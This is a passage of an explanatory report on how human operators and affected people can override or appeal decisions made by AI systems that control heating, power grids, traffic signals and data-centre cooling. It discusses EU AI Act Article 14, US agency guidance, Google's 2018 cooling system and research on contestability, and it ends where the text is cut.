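# Override and appeal in AI systems that control physical infrastructure

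## How AI controls physical systems, and what it means to override it

AI systems now help to run power networks, the heating and cooling of buildings, traffic signals and fleets of vehicles. Some only advise human operators, while others adjust the equipment directly and so determine who gets electricity, heat or road space, and when. An override is an action by a person that replaces, reverses or halts such a decision in time to affect the outcome. An appeal is a request that someone with authority review the decision and change it or remedy its effects. People often use "override" for both, and for several other things.

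*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) simulates a case in which heating software in a community centre lowers the temperature for the night at 20:00 on a cold evening. A group of older people is in the building until 22:00, so the early cut leaves them uncomfortable for two hours. The software has followed its schedule correctly, but the schedule doesn't match when people go home.

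### The control loop

The software in this case is the controller, because it reads measurements and sets the equipment. The operator is the organisation or duty staff responsible for running it. The older people are affected parties, because they bear its effects without running it.

Before 20:00, a sensor measures the air temperature, say 20.5 °C. The controller compares the reading with the set-point, the temperature it has to hold, and opens the valve that lets hot water into the heating coil. Warmer air reaches the room, the sensor measures again, and the controller uses the new reading to choose its next action. This is called feedback. When software acts on the equipment directly like this, without a person approving each action, the arrangement is called closed-loop control.

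The calculation in the middle is usually old and simple. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes the proportional-integral-derivative controller as still the most popular kind in industry. It works from the current gap between the reading and the set-point, the gap accumulated so far, and how fast the gap is changing. The paper also gives a representative schedule for a building, with a set-point of 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 07:00 to 22:00 and 60 °F (about 15.6 °C) overnight. The community centre's schedule lowers the set-point two hours earlier, and feedback can't correct this because the loop only brings the room towards the set-point, which is itself wrong after 20:00.

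How long the staff have to notice depends on the building. The simplest model in the same review treats a room as a store of heat with a leak:

C × dT/dt = (T_out − T) / R + Q

T is the room temperature and T_out the outdoor temperature. C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, R is the walls' resistance to heat loss, and Q is the heat arriving from the heating system, the sun, and people and equipment indoors. When Q is zero, the room drifts towards the outdoor temperature at a rate that depends on R times C. If R times C is 20 hours and it is 0 °C outside, a room at 21 °C falls to 20 °C in about an hour and to 19 °C in two. These numbers are only illustrative, and a draughty hall would cool faster. Engineers use "time to harm" to mean the time between a wrong action by the controller and damage that nobody can any longer prevent. In this hall, somebody has perhaps an hour to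 act before the group starts to feel cold.

### How much authority the AI has

A simple timer could make the community centre's mistake, and so could an AI system that has learned when the building usually empties. What an override has to do depends on how directly the AI controls the valve.

AI has the least control when it only advises and a person acts. On 17 July 2026 Vancouver began a pilot of Project Green Light, in which Google uses driving data from Google Maps to suggest new timings for traffic signals. According to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026), Google has no connection to the city's signals, and the city decides whether to adopt any suggestion. About 20 cities take part. In Boston, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, engineers get a notification and a link to a dashboard showing the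 proposed change, such as taking a few seconds off one phase of the signal. City of Boston's *Project Green Light* reports Google's claim that engineers can put a change into effect in as little as five minutes. They can refuse a change by doing nothing, which leaves the old timing in place. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* found that engineers in Manchester often ignored the suggestions, in many instances because they had chosen the existing timings deliberately, for example to favour bus routes.

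Much of the AI in electricity companies likewise does not control equipment directly. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists forecasting demand and ranking maintenance work among its uses. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Energy Department funding for tools that support grid operators in real time.

An AI system with more authority chooses set-points within limits, and a conventional controller then works to reach them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts the best-documented live case in buildings, a set of experiments reported in 2022. In these, a learning system picked the set-points for the cooling plant of two commercial buildings. At each step it generated many permitted actions and discarded any whose predicted effects, plus a margin for uncertainty, went outside the bounds.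 If no safe action remained, it handed control back to the building's existing operating sequence. Current designs still follow this layout. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe systems that forecast conditions and suggest set-points, which the building's standard control loops then apply. Because the older controllers keep running underneath, the building still has a working heating or cooling system if the AI is removed.

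When AI controls equipment directly, a person may not review its actions before they take effect. RAND, a US research organisation, describes AI now coming into use that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, says that some modern local controllers on industrial sites run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads.

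*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to control a hotel's chilled-water valves directly. Every five minutes, the system computes a position between 0 and 100% for each valve, and a fixed rule lets the valve move by at most 10 percentage points from its last position. Wrong commands would therefore take at least 50 minutes to close a fully open valve, which gives staff some time to respond. So far the system has run only in shadow mode on 104 units, logging commands that the building never executes, so its direct control of the valves is still untested.

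Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also classify AI control by what the person does. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens. A human "on the loop" watches a system that acts on its own and can interrupt it. A human "in command" sets the goals and limits beforehand. A fully automated system runs with no routine human involvement. They consider the distinction between approving and interrupting crucial, and they expect real infrastructure to mix all four arrangements. Green Light keeps a human in the loop. The community centre has, at best, a human on the loop, and that person may well have left by 20:00.

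### Four things people call an override

The smallest intervention changes one decision. In the cold hall, a member of staff tells the controller that people are still present, and the set-point goes back to 21 °C until 22:00. Mushkani's simulation gives staff this power. The override takes seconds to use, though the room takes longer to recover, and it requires no knowledge of heating plant, so the operator could give it to a caretaker or whoever runs the evening group. Its weakness is that the controller otherwise carries on as before, so the temperature will drop at 20:00 the next day unless someone corrects the schedule. Scientific American reports that Seattle's transport department made a similarly small intervention when it reversed one traffic-signal timing that Green Light had recommended, because the change brought no net benefit.

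Taking manual control goes further, because a person now does the controller's job. A technician opens the heating valve by hand, or from the building's control screen, and leaves it open. This deals with faults that a new set-point would not fix, such as a sensor beside a radiator that reads 24 °C while the far end of the hall is at 17 °C. But it also breaks the control loop, so the valve no longer adjusts automatically as the hall warms up. A trained person has to adjust it for as long as manual control lasts. CISA and its partner agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

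If staff switch the controller off, the result depends on what the equipment does without it. If the valve closes, the hall and every other room on the same system end up colder than the night schedule would have made them. If the valve sticks open, the building overheats. Engineers use "fallback" for the simpler, pre-tested way of running a system to which an override hands control, and "safe state" for a condition in which the equipment can remain without causing harm. Neither necessarily means that the equipment is off. In Mushkani's design, the fallback for buildings holds occupied rooms between 20 and 24 °C, keeps carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million, and cancels the night reduction while vulnerable groups are present. With a fallback like that, stopping the controller is quick and works even when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong. It also cancels the controller's good decisions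 along with the bad one, for everyone in the building, which is a reason to let only duty staff do it.

The remaining meaning of override is an appeal. The next morning, a member of the group writes to the centre's manager. The letter comes too late to warm the room, and the reply may take weeks. But anyone can write one, and it can lead to remedies that the staff couldn't provide on the night. The manager can permanently move the heating reduction to 22:00 or refund the hire of the hall. To decide fairly, the manager has to find out what the controller did, which may be hard with AI. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If nobody can reconstruct the decision, the manager has only the member's account to go on.

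### Why physical decisions are different

A tax office that wrongly refuses a refund can pay it later with interest, though the delay may cause real hardship. Physical effects are often harder to undo, and some occur before anybody has noticed the decision. RAND describes AI as creating a grid that works by the second, much faster than its human operators can respond. Sharma and Pursiainen add that infrastructure is tightly coupled, so a small fault can spread and grow into a system-wide outage, often escalating in electricity and communications. CISA and its partners say that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

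Stopping a physical system is an action with its own risks. A vehicle that halts in a live lane becomes an obstacle, and a junction whose signals go dark still has traffic arriving from every side. Cutting electricity to protect a network can leave someone without a working lift or medical equipment. Pausing running equipment while someone reviews a decision may therefore be more dangerous than letting it continue, whereas suspending an administrative decision during a review is usually the cautious choice.

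These systems also affect many people at once. Google says, in a figure repeated by Daily Hive, that more than 55 million vehicles a month crossed intersections optimised through Green Light as of summer 2025. Nobody made a separate decision about each of those drivers, and a change that helps them may make people on foot wait longer. RAND raises a harsher possibility for power, that an AI system optimising the whole grid might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes. Overrides also affect people other than those they help. Keeping one group warm uses energy that somebody pays for, and a longer walk signal holds up a bus.

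The time available varies enormously between systems. The table gives the closest available figures for four of them. None is a measured time to harm, so they are useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

| What the controller governs | Time scale | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Grid frequency, which shifts when supply and demand fall out of balance | Milliseconds for the fastest balancing | Sharma and Pursiainen, on tasks for which people are physically too slow |
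| A moving vehicle | Seconds or less: at 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres each second | Arithmetic from the speed |
| A traffic-signal cycle | About a minute: pedestrians wait at most 60 seconds at red under the fallback, against a median of 90 seconds under the adaptive controller | Mushkani, design value and simulation |
| Room temperature | Several minutes between one control action and the next | Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, on the slow response of room air |

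A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in the two seconds a supervisor might need to react. The grid's fastest tasks happen too quickly for anyone to react, so people can control them only in advance, by setting limits and testing the fallback. People still have authority over these tasks, but they have to use it before they know what will go wrong. When an AI system leaves a hall too cold, there is plenty of time to correct the mistake, but the people who feel the cold may have no access to the controls.

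Engineers, public agencies and researchers take three broad positions on what should follow. The first is that operators must always be able to take control back from the software. The second, which Mushkani defends, is that the people affected need powers of their own to halt a decision and demand a review of it. The third is that designers should limit human override, because people who intervene often fail or do harm.

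## The case for an override in the operator's hands

Engineers build a controller for the conditions they expect, and they set its limits from the same expectations. In the community centre, any sensible limits would have allowed the night temperature, which is right when the building is empty, so no alarm would have sounded. A caretaker walking past the hall at 20:00 would have heard people inside and known that the night temperature was wrong. An occupancy sensor would prevent this mistake, but the next one will probably involve something else that nobody thought to measure.

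The argument for an operator's override starts from the gap between what the designers foresaw and what the staff can see. That gap can widen with use. In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies warn of "model drift", in which an AI model becomes less accurate because the data it receives differs from its training data, for instance after a plant changes its processes. Staff have evidence that doesn't pass through the AI. The agencies suggest training them to check its output against a separate temperature or vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

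The argument also depends on responsibility, because better information doesn't by itself settle who should have the power to override. "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write, meaning the physical safety of people and property around the equipment. A duty manager who will have to answer for a burst water main can't meet that responsibility without the power to countermand the valve command that causes it. The software can't take on that responsibility. The vendor could, but its engineers aren't on site and will usually know less about current conditions than the staff do. The power should therefore go to someone who is answerable and close enough to know what is happening.

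Staff don't have to be right most of the time for this to work. Suppose a justified override prevents a loss B, a mistaken one costs C, and staff are right in a fraction p of the cases in which they override. Letting them do so is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a correct override prevents £20,000 of flood damage and a mistaken one wastes £200 of energy (invented figures). Overriding is then worthwhile if staff are right more than about 1% of the time. This threshold depends heavily on the fallback. Where a mistaken override does as much harm as the fault itself, as it might with a vehicle that stops in a live lane, staff have to be right more than half the time. The case for an operator override is therefore much stronger for a slow heating system with a dependable fallback than for a moving car.

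*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to safeguard against its risks. Lawmakers and public agencies have started to write the operator's override into rules and guidance, and the European Union has gone furthest.

### Article 14, clause by clause

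The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 14 covers human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the "provider", the company that develops the system, from the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. For infrastructure, the deployer is the operator.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the article's wording as of 27 July 2026. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the operator to put in place. The people overseeing the system must be able to do five things, each "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a city uses an AI controller to adjust its traffic lights, and control-room staff oversee it.

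Under clause (a), the staff must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. For example, they might need to know that its cameras undercount cyclists at dusk, and have a display that makes it easy to spot a junction stuck on red.

Clause (b) deals with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Its wording is rather weak, because it requires only that staff be able "to remain aware" of the tendency, particularly when a system gives them recommendations. Nobody has to show that they resist it in practice.

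Under clause (c), the staff must be able to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. If the controller lengthens a green phase, the staff should be able to tell whether it has detected a queue or has lost a camera and is working from a forecast.

Clause (d) contains the override in its narrow sense. Staff must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The clause does not require them to prove a fault first. For example, they could restore the old timing at one junction because a football match has just ended, while the controller keeps running the rest of the city.

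Clause (e) covers stopping the whole system. Staff must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, and it must stop in a safe state. For traffic lights, that state is probably a fixed-time plan, since switching them off would hardly be safe, so the provider has to design a fallback as well as a way to stop the system.

The earlier clauses matter because staff who don't understand the system have no sound basis for overriding it. But all five clauses describe what staff must be able to do, and Article 14 leaves it to them to decide when an override is warranted.

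### Which infrastructure the duty covers, and from when

The high-risk infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of the Act's Annex III are AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret "safety component" narrowly. The system has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, and so prevent injury or damage to property, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, triggering a safe stop, or supervising another safety system. Software that only makes the infrastructure cheaper or more efficient to run doesn't qualify.

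An AI system falls into this category only if an EU member state has also formally identified its user as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same system falls outside the category when an organisation without that status uses it.

The Commission's examples show where it would draw the line.

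| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | Direct effect on road safety |
| Analyses traffic without changing the signals | No | Gives insights only; traffic systems can work without it |
| Senses pressure in a water network | Yes | Safety component in drinking-water supply |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Prevents damage to the centre and injury to people |
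| Forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm, though errors can affect grid stability |

On these examples, Google's Green Light would probably fall outside, since it only suggests timings. But having an engineer approve each change would not be enough to exempt it, because the Commission holds that classification depends on a system's purpose, which human involvement can't change.

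Some of the electricity examples are hard to reconcile. The draft classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. A product could easily fit both descriptions. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a German law firm's commentary, adds that a system can become a safety component because its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. That test might cover some optimisation software, but its scope is uncertain because the draft's infrastructure chapter gives most weight to the protective function.

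Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This makes sense as a measure of risk, but it means that an operator's AI system may not count as high-risk if the operator has a good independent backup. Article 14 would then no longer require the override that would hand control to that backup.

The community centre clearly isn't covered, because the heating category applies to companies that run district heating or cooling, not to a single building's boiler. The draft also excludes components that prevent only non-physical harm, such as an infringement of rights, so designing a system to share out heat fairly wouldn't make it a safety component.

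The draft guidelines could still change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported on 20 November that the consultation had closed in July and that the Commission had not adopted a final version. Even the final guidelines won't be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain in their general part that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

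The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. A system in service by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city's traffic department will therefore have to meet Article 14 eventually, but a private water company that installs a controller in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may not have to.

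Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. So far they have published one such standard, on quality management.

### What the joint guidance asks for

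The guidance from CISA and its partners applies now but is voluntary. It covers operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, and gives more practical detail than Article 14.

The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. Where AI does update the control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor gives a conflicting reading. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also decide in advance how poor the AI's performance can get before the system defaults to non-AI control, and write down how to bypass or replace the AI in an emergency.

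Part of this work comes before installation. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies therefore advise operators to specify in their contracts when they can disable the AI features, and to ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud. Otherwise, an operator might discover during a fault that only the vendor can switch the AI off.

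The agencies recommend training that maintains staff's manual skills so they can run the equipment alongside the AI, with clear procedures for stepping in. They also regard human involvement as practice, because people who regularly take part in decisions stay trained for emergencies. This is a reason to involve staff even when the AI rarely makes mistakes. A drawback is that false alarms from the AI can distract operators and cause needless shutdowns, which the agencies list among the risks.

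The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. A language model can fabricate a plausible but false answer. Engineers also usually build some randomness into it, so the same input may produce different outputs, which makes it poorly suited to responding to a dangerous pressure reading. The agencies see language models mostly in business networks, and smaller predictive models nearer the machinery. Their advice does not rule out using a language model to help plan maintenance.

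NIST, the US federal standards institute, is preparing a more specific document, a "profile" that adapts its voluntary framework for managing AI risks to critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the profile's intended scope on 7 April: predictable behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", which means losing function gradually instead of all at once. One of its examples is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully while alerting human supervisors to take further measures.

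The concept note contains no requirements yet and is a request for material from infrastructure companies, regulators and researchers. No draft of the profile appears to have followed by early December 2026, and the underlying framework is under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST is also planning guidance on responding to AI incidents. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If they are right, operators will have to handle those failures with limits set in advance, as they already do for the grid's fastest tasks.

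### Google's data-centre cooling in 2018

Google's data-centre cooling is a useful example because its designers combined automatic limits with a way for operators to take over from the AI. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, and data-centre staff decided whether to adopt them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the energy savings in the cooling systems at around 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without it. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

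Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The AI estimated its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discarded those with low confidence. From the rest, it chose the ones that would use the least energy without breaking safety constraints that the data centre's operators had written.

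The chosen commands then went back to the data centre, where the local control system checked them again, this time against its own constraints, and carried them out only if they passed. A mistake in the cloud software therefore couldn't reach the equipment unless the local check also missed it. But both checks can catch only the kinds of trouble that somebody thought to write down.

Operators could leave AI control at any time, and their override took priority over any command from the AI. Control then returned to the on-site rules that had run the cooling before. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao also mention that these switches were smooth, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment.

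DeepMind accepted smaller energy savings as a result of these precautions, which kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better after nine months. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said he was amazed that the AI had learned to exploit winter weather by producing colder water than normal. An unexpected action isn't necessarily wrong, and an operator who had overridden this one because it looked strange would have wasted energy.

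The case is encouraging but thin evidence for the operator's override. The account comes from the company that built the system, and it omits how often staff used the override, whether they had good reasons, and how long the handover took. Cooling also changes slowly enough for a five-minute cycle to work, so we can learn little from the design about equipment that can fail in a second.

The Google example is also historical, and we can't tell from Gamble and Gao's account how the company's data centres run today. Later cooling systems from other projects, such as the one tested in two commercial buildings, use much of the same layout. The hotel system that Ali and colleagues described is still in shadow mode, so it has less authority than Google's had eight years earlier.

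Article 14 might not apply to a system like Google's even after 2027. Data-centre services are on the Commission's list of critical digital infrastructure, but this controller was meant to save energy, and a separate local system checked its commands. Google and DeepMind built the override years before the Act existed, presumably because overheating would be expensive.

### Response times, tests and who holds the power

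None of these texts specifies how quickly an override has to work. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no time limit and no test of whether a typical operator would notice and correct a fault. Its nearest thing to a measurable rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no similar rule for infrastructure, though the Act's other articles or the missing technical standards might supply one.

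In the joint guidance's fictional example about predicting generator failures, the company wants 30 days' warning and 25% less downtime. These targets measure the AI's usefulness, but the agencies give no figure for how quickly or reliably staff should be able to take over. They leave each operator to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, partly because timing requirements differ so much between sectors. Sheh and Stanley promise "measurable steps" in the NIST profile but haven't yet proposed any. Gamble and Gao give the length of the AI's cycle but no time for the human handover.

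The time to harm varies too widely across infrastructure for a single time limit to make sense. A regulator could instead require each operator to state the time to harm for its own system and then show, in a drill, that staff can detect a fault and reach the fallback within that time. Without a requirement like this, a control room could meet the wording of clause (e) with a stop button that nobody would press in time.

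The texts also give the override to the operator alone. Article 14 refers to the people who hold the oversight role. An operator could include a caretaker among them, but the article gives residents and passengers no right to be included. Other parts of the Act do have provisions for affected people. CISA and its partners address infrastructure owners and operators. NIST invites comments from a wider public but intends the profile to guide operators.

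This mattered less in Google's data centres, because the company that held the override would also have borne most of the cost of overheated servers. In the community centre, the evening group gets cold, but a rule like Article 14 would give the override to staff who may already have gone home.

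## The case for a stop and an appeal in the hands of the people affected

The evening group in the community centre would notice the mistake first, because they would feel the hall getting cold. The operator's records would show that the schedule ran correctly and the heating bill was slightly lower.

The argument for giving affected people powers of their own is that operators can easily miss harms to them, and sometimes gain from those harms. Managers and regulators tend to judge operators on cost and throughput, and some harms don't show up in those figures. Suppose a new signal plan would save each of 900 drivers an hour 4 seconds and make each of 40 pedestrians wait 40 seconds longer (invented figures). The drivers gain 3,600 seconds in total and the pedestrians lose 1,600, so a controller designed to minimise total delay adopts the plan. If its sensors count only vehicles, it ignores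 the pedestrians' loss entirely. The city's traffic figures improve either way. The control room staff haven't been careless, but giving them an override wouldn't help, because they have no reason to use it.

The pedestrians have a reason to object, and they have evidence, such as knowing that the wait is now so long that schoolchildren cross on red. Operators' staff deserve an override partly because they know things about the equipment that a distant vendor doesn't. By the same reasoning, the people who live with the effects should have some power too.

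The people affected also have a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on how much they know. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal tradition that people can contest decisions that seriously affect them. US proposals at the time relied mostly on checking whole systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban want the individual right as well, because a system that passes an audit can still treat a particular person badly. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions in transparent urban AI*, add that AI in city infrastructure carries out public policy, so its users are citizens as well as customers and are entitled to democratic control over that policy.

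The argument's weak point is that people who feel a harm often don't know its cause, or what other harm stopping it could cause. A resident whose lights go out can't tell whether the controller cut power to her street by mistake or to prevent a much larger blackout. The sensible version is therefore to give people a limited stop, followed by a review, as Mushkani's proposed right to override does.

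### What drivers wanted from a charging point

At the time of Alfrink and colleagues' study, 452 of Amsterdam's 2,503 public charging stations charged cars faster when solar power was available and slower when the grid was busy. The city and its partners wanted drivers to see why their car was charging slowly, so they built a full-size cardboard charging point with a tablet on top that listed the rules for setting the speed and each rule's effect. One rule gave shared cars priority over private ones. The researchers took the model to a fast-charging site, asked nine drivers to use it while thinking aloud, then interviewed them.

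The experts on the project expected that drivers who could see the rules would judge them fair and accept them. Most drivers didn't care much that software was making the decisions, and one said she didn't think she should have a choice where the collective interest was at stake. But many disliked the shared-car rule, and many mistook the rules on the screen for options they could select. When they found they couldn't change anything, some asked what the information was for, and one driver said that if everything is automatic, "then you can only grumble about it".

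Most participants said that if they disagreed with a decision, they would look for another charging point. Only one mentioned making the disagreement public, by tweeting. Alfrink and colleagues describe this using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", taking your custom elsewhere, and "voice", speaking up to get something changed. They conclude that public AI systems need clearer channels for voice.

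The study is weak evidence because it involved only nine mostly well-educated drivers and a cardboard prototype, and the stakes were low, since street charging is usually a top-up. If anything, though, it understates people's need for a say, because these drivers could go elsewhere. A household can't switch to another power network for the evening, and a child who crosses the same road to school every day can avoid the junction only by walking further.

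*Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) defines contestability as "openness and responsivity to dispute" and describes how Amsterdam added some of it late. The city uses camera cars to read number plates and detect unpaid parking. Any parcel courier could have predicted that some of the drivers caught would deserve an exemption, for example because they were unloading at the kerb, but the city realised this only after the cars were on the streets. It then added a human check before each fine and a web page where drivers can view the photographs and object.

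### The passenger's emergency signal

Railways gave passengers a limited power of this kind in the nineteenth century. In July 1864 a robber fatally attacked the banker Thomas Briggs in a closed compartment of a London train. Carriages had no corridors, so a passenger in danger could not reach the guard or the driver before the next station. The murder strengthened existing calls for a way to raise the alarm, and the Regulation of Railways Act 1868 required every passenger train that ran more than 20 miles without stopping to have a way for passengers to communicate with the staff in charge.

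Under the Act, a company that failed to provide the signal faced a fine of up to £10, and a passenger who used it "without reasonable and sufficient cause" faced one of up to £5. That wording protected a passenger who raised the alarm for a good reason but turned out to be wrong.

The early passenger alarm was typically a cord that rang a bell, and the staff decided whether to stop the train. On later trains, pulling the chain applied the brake. On many modern trains, a passenger who notices something wrong in the carriage can still trigger the brake, but the driver, who knows where it is safe to stop, can delay it so that the train doesn't halt in a tunnel where nobody could reach it.

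A similar arrangement would suit the community centre. A button in the hall could hold the temperature at 21 °C for an hour and alert the duty staff, who would then decide what to do. A false alarm would waste an hour's heating. The comparison with trains works less well for electricity, because passengers who stop a train also delay themselves, which discourages frivolous use, whereas a resident who cancels a power cut gets her lights back while another street may lose its supply.

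### What an appeal has to settle

An appeal can prevent only the harm that is still to come when somebody decides it. If a harm would last for a time D at a steady rate, and the appeal takes a time A to decide, the largest share of the harm that the appeal can prevent is

1 − A/D

and it prevents nothing if A is longer than D.

Suppose a controller cuts power to several streets from 17:00 to 21:00, and a resident on one of them depends on an electric oxygen concentrator with a two-hour battery. An appeal that takes ten days would not protect her. Someone would have to decide it before the battery runs out at 19:00 and have the authority to restore her supply at once, which would make the appeal an override in effect. She needs a telephone line to duty staff who can reconnect her building.

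The signal plan adds 40 seconds to each crossing, so someone who crosses twice a day loses about eight hours over a year. If an appeal takes 60 days, she loses 80 minutes before the decision, and a successful appeal saves her the other 6.8 hours, or 84% of the total. An override at the kerb would help her much less, because she would have to repeat it at every crossing. An appeal could also help after the power cut if the controller keeps choosing the same streets, because the harm then comes from the whole series of cuts.

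Whoever designs the appeal has to decide who may bring it. Few people will write a letter about a 40-second delay, even if hundreds of them lose eight hours a year each. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Some submitters wanted groups to be able to bring a challenge together, or organisations to bring one on someone else's behalf. Victoria's information commissioner also wanted to allow challenges from people whom an algorithm might affect in future. Under rules like these, a school could appeal against the signal plan on behalf of its pupils. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they reveal little about what the people most at risk would want.

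People also need to know that there is a decision to appeal. A household can't tell a power cut that an AI system chose from an ordinary fault. *Challenging the Machine*, a commentary from Stanford University's CISAC, says the US Constitution requires understandable notice for a wide range of government decisions. For a power cut, that could be a text message giving the reason, the expected duration and a number to call.

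Whether to suspend the decision during the appeal depends on how suspension would affect other people. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of the existing schemes that Kaminski and Urban compare, a cardholder can withhold a disputed payment for up to 90 days while the card company investigates. This is fairly harmless, because the cardholder can still pay later. Suspending the signal plan is nearly as easy, since the city still has the old timings and knows how they perform. But suspending a power cut forces the operator to disconnect somebody else, because the shortage remains.

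An operator that hears appeals can reverse its own decision quickly, but it would be judging its own case. An ombudsman or a court is usually more independent but slower. An appeal could go to the operator first, with a deadline, and then to an outside body. Human review won't necessarily improve decisions. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding it even to a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes.

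A reviewer needs a standard to check the decision against. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) point out that an explanation of how a system reached a decision doesn't establish whether the decision broke a rule. They propose that the organisation specify in advance, in precise, checkable terms, what its system must and mustn't do, and that it record the inputs, relevant circumstances and software version behind each decision. When someone contests a decision, the reviewer checks the record against the specification. For a pedestrian crossing, the specification might be that nobody who presses the button waits longer than 90 seconds, which a reviewer can check in the log within minutes.

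This method can miss a bad rule, which matters for infrastructure. The community centre's controller followed its schedule exactly, so a check against the specification would find nothing wrong and the group would lose its appeal. A reviewer must therefore be able to find that the rule itself is bad. Some of the Australian submissions called for people to be able to challenge a system's design as well as its output.

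The remedy is the hardest part to get right when the harm is physical. The submissions mention a new decision, compensation, or reversal of the effects, but nobody can reverse two hours without oxygen equipment. The resident could receive compensation. The operator could also add her building to a list of those the controller may not disconnect, which would probably be worth more to her.

Lawmakers also have to decide how much of this to fix in advance. Kaminski and Urban sort contestation schemes along two axes: precise rules versus open standards, and rights to a procedure versus rights to a particular outcome. The invented examples below apply the combinations to the crossing.

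| | Precise rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The city answers every complaint within ten working days | The city gives every complaint a fair hearing |
| Outcome | Nobody waits longer than 90 seconds | Waits are reasonable for everyone who uses the crossing |

A rule that sets a precise outcome is the easiest for a pedestrian to use, because she can prove a breach with a stopwatch. It also leaves the city the least room to respond to unexpected events, such as an evacuation that needs a long green phase for vehicles.

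### What European law gives a resident

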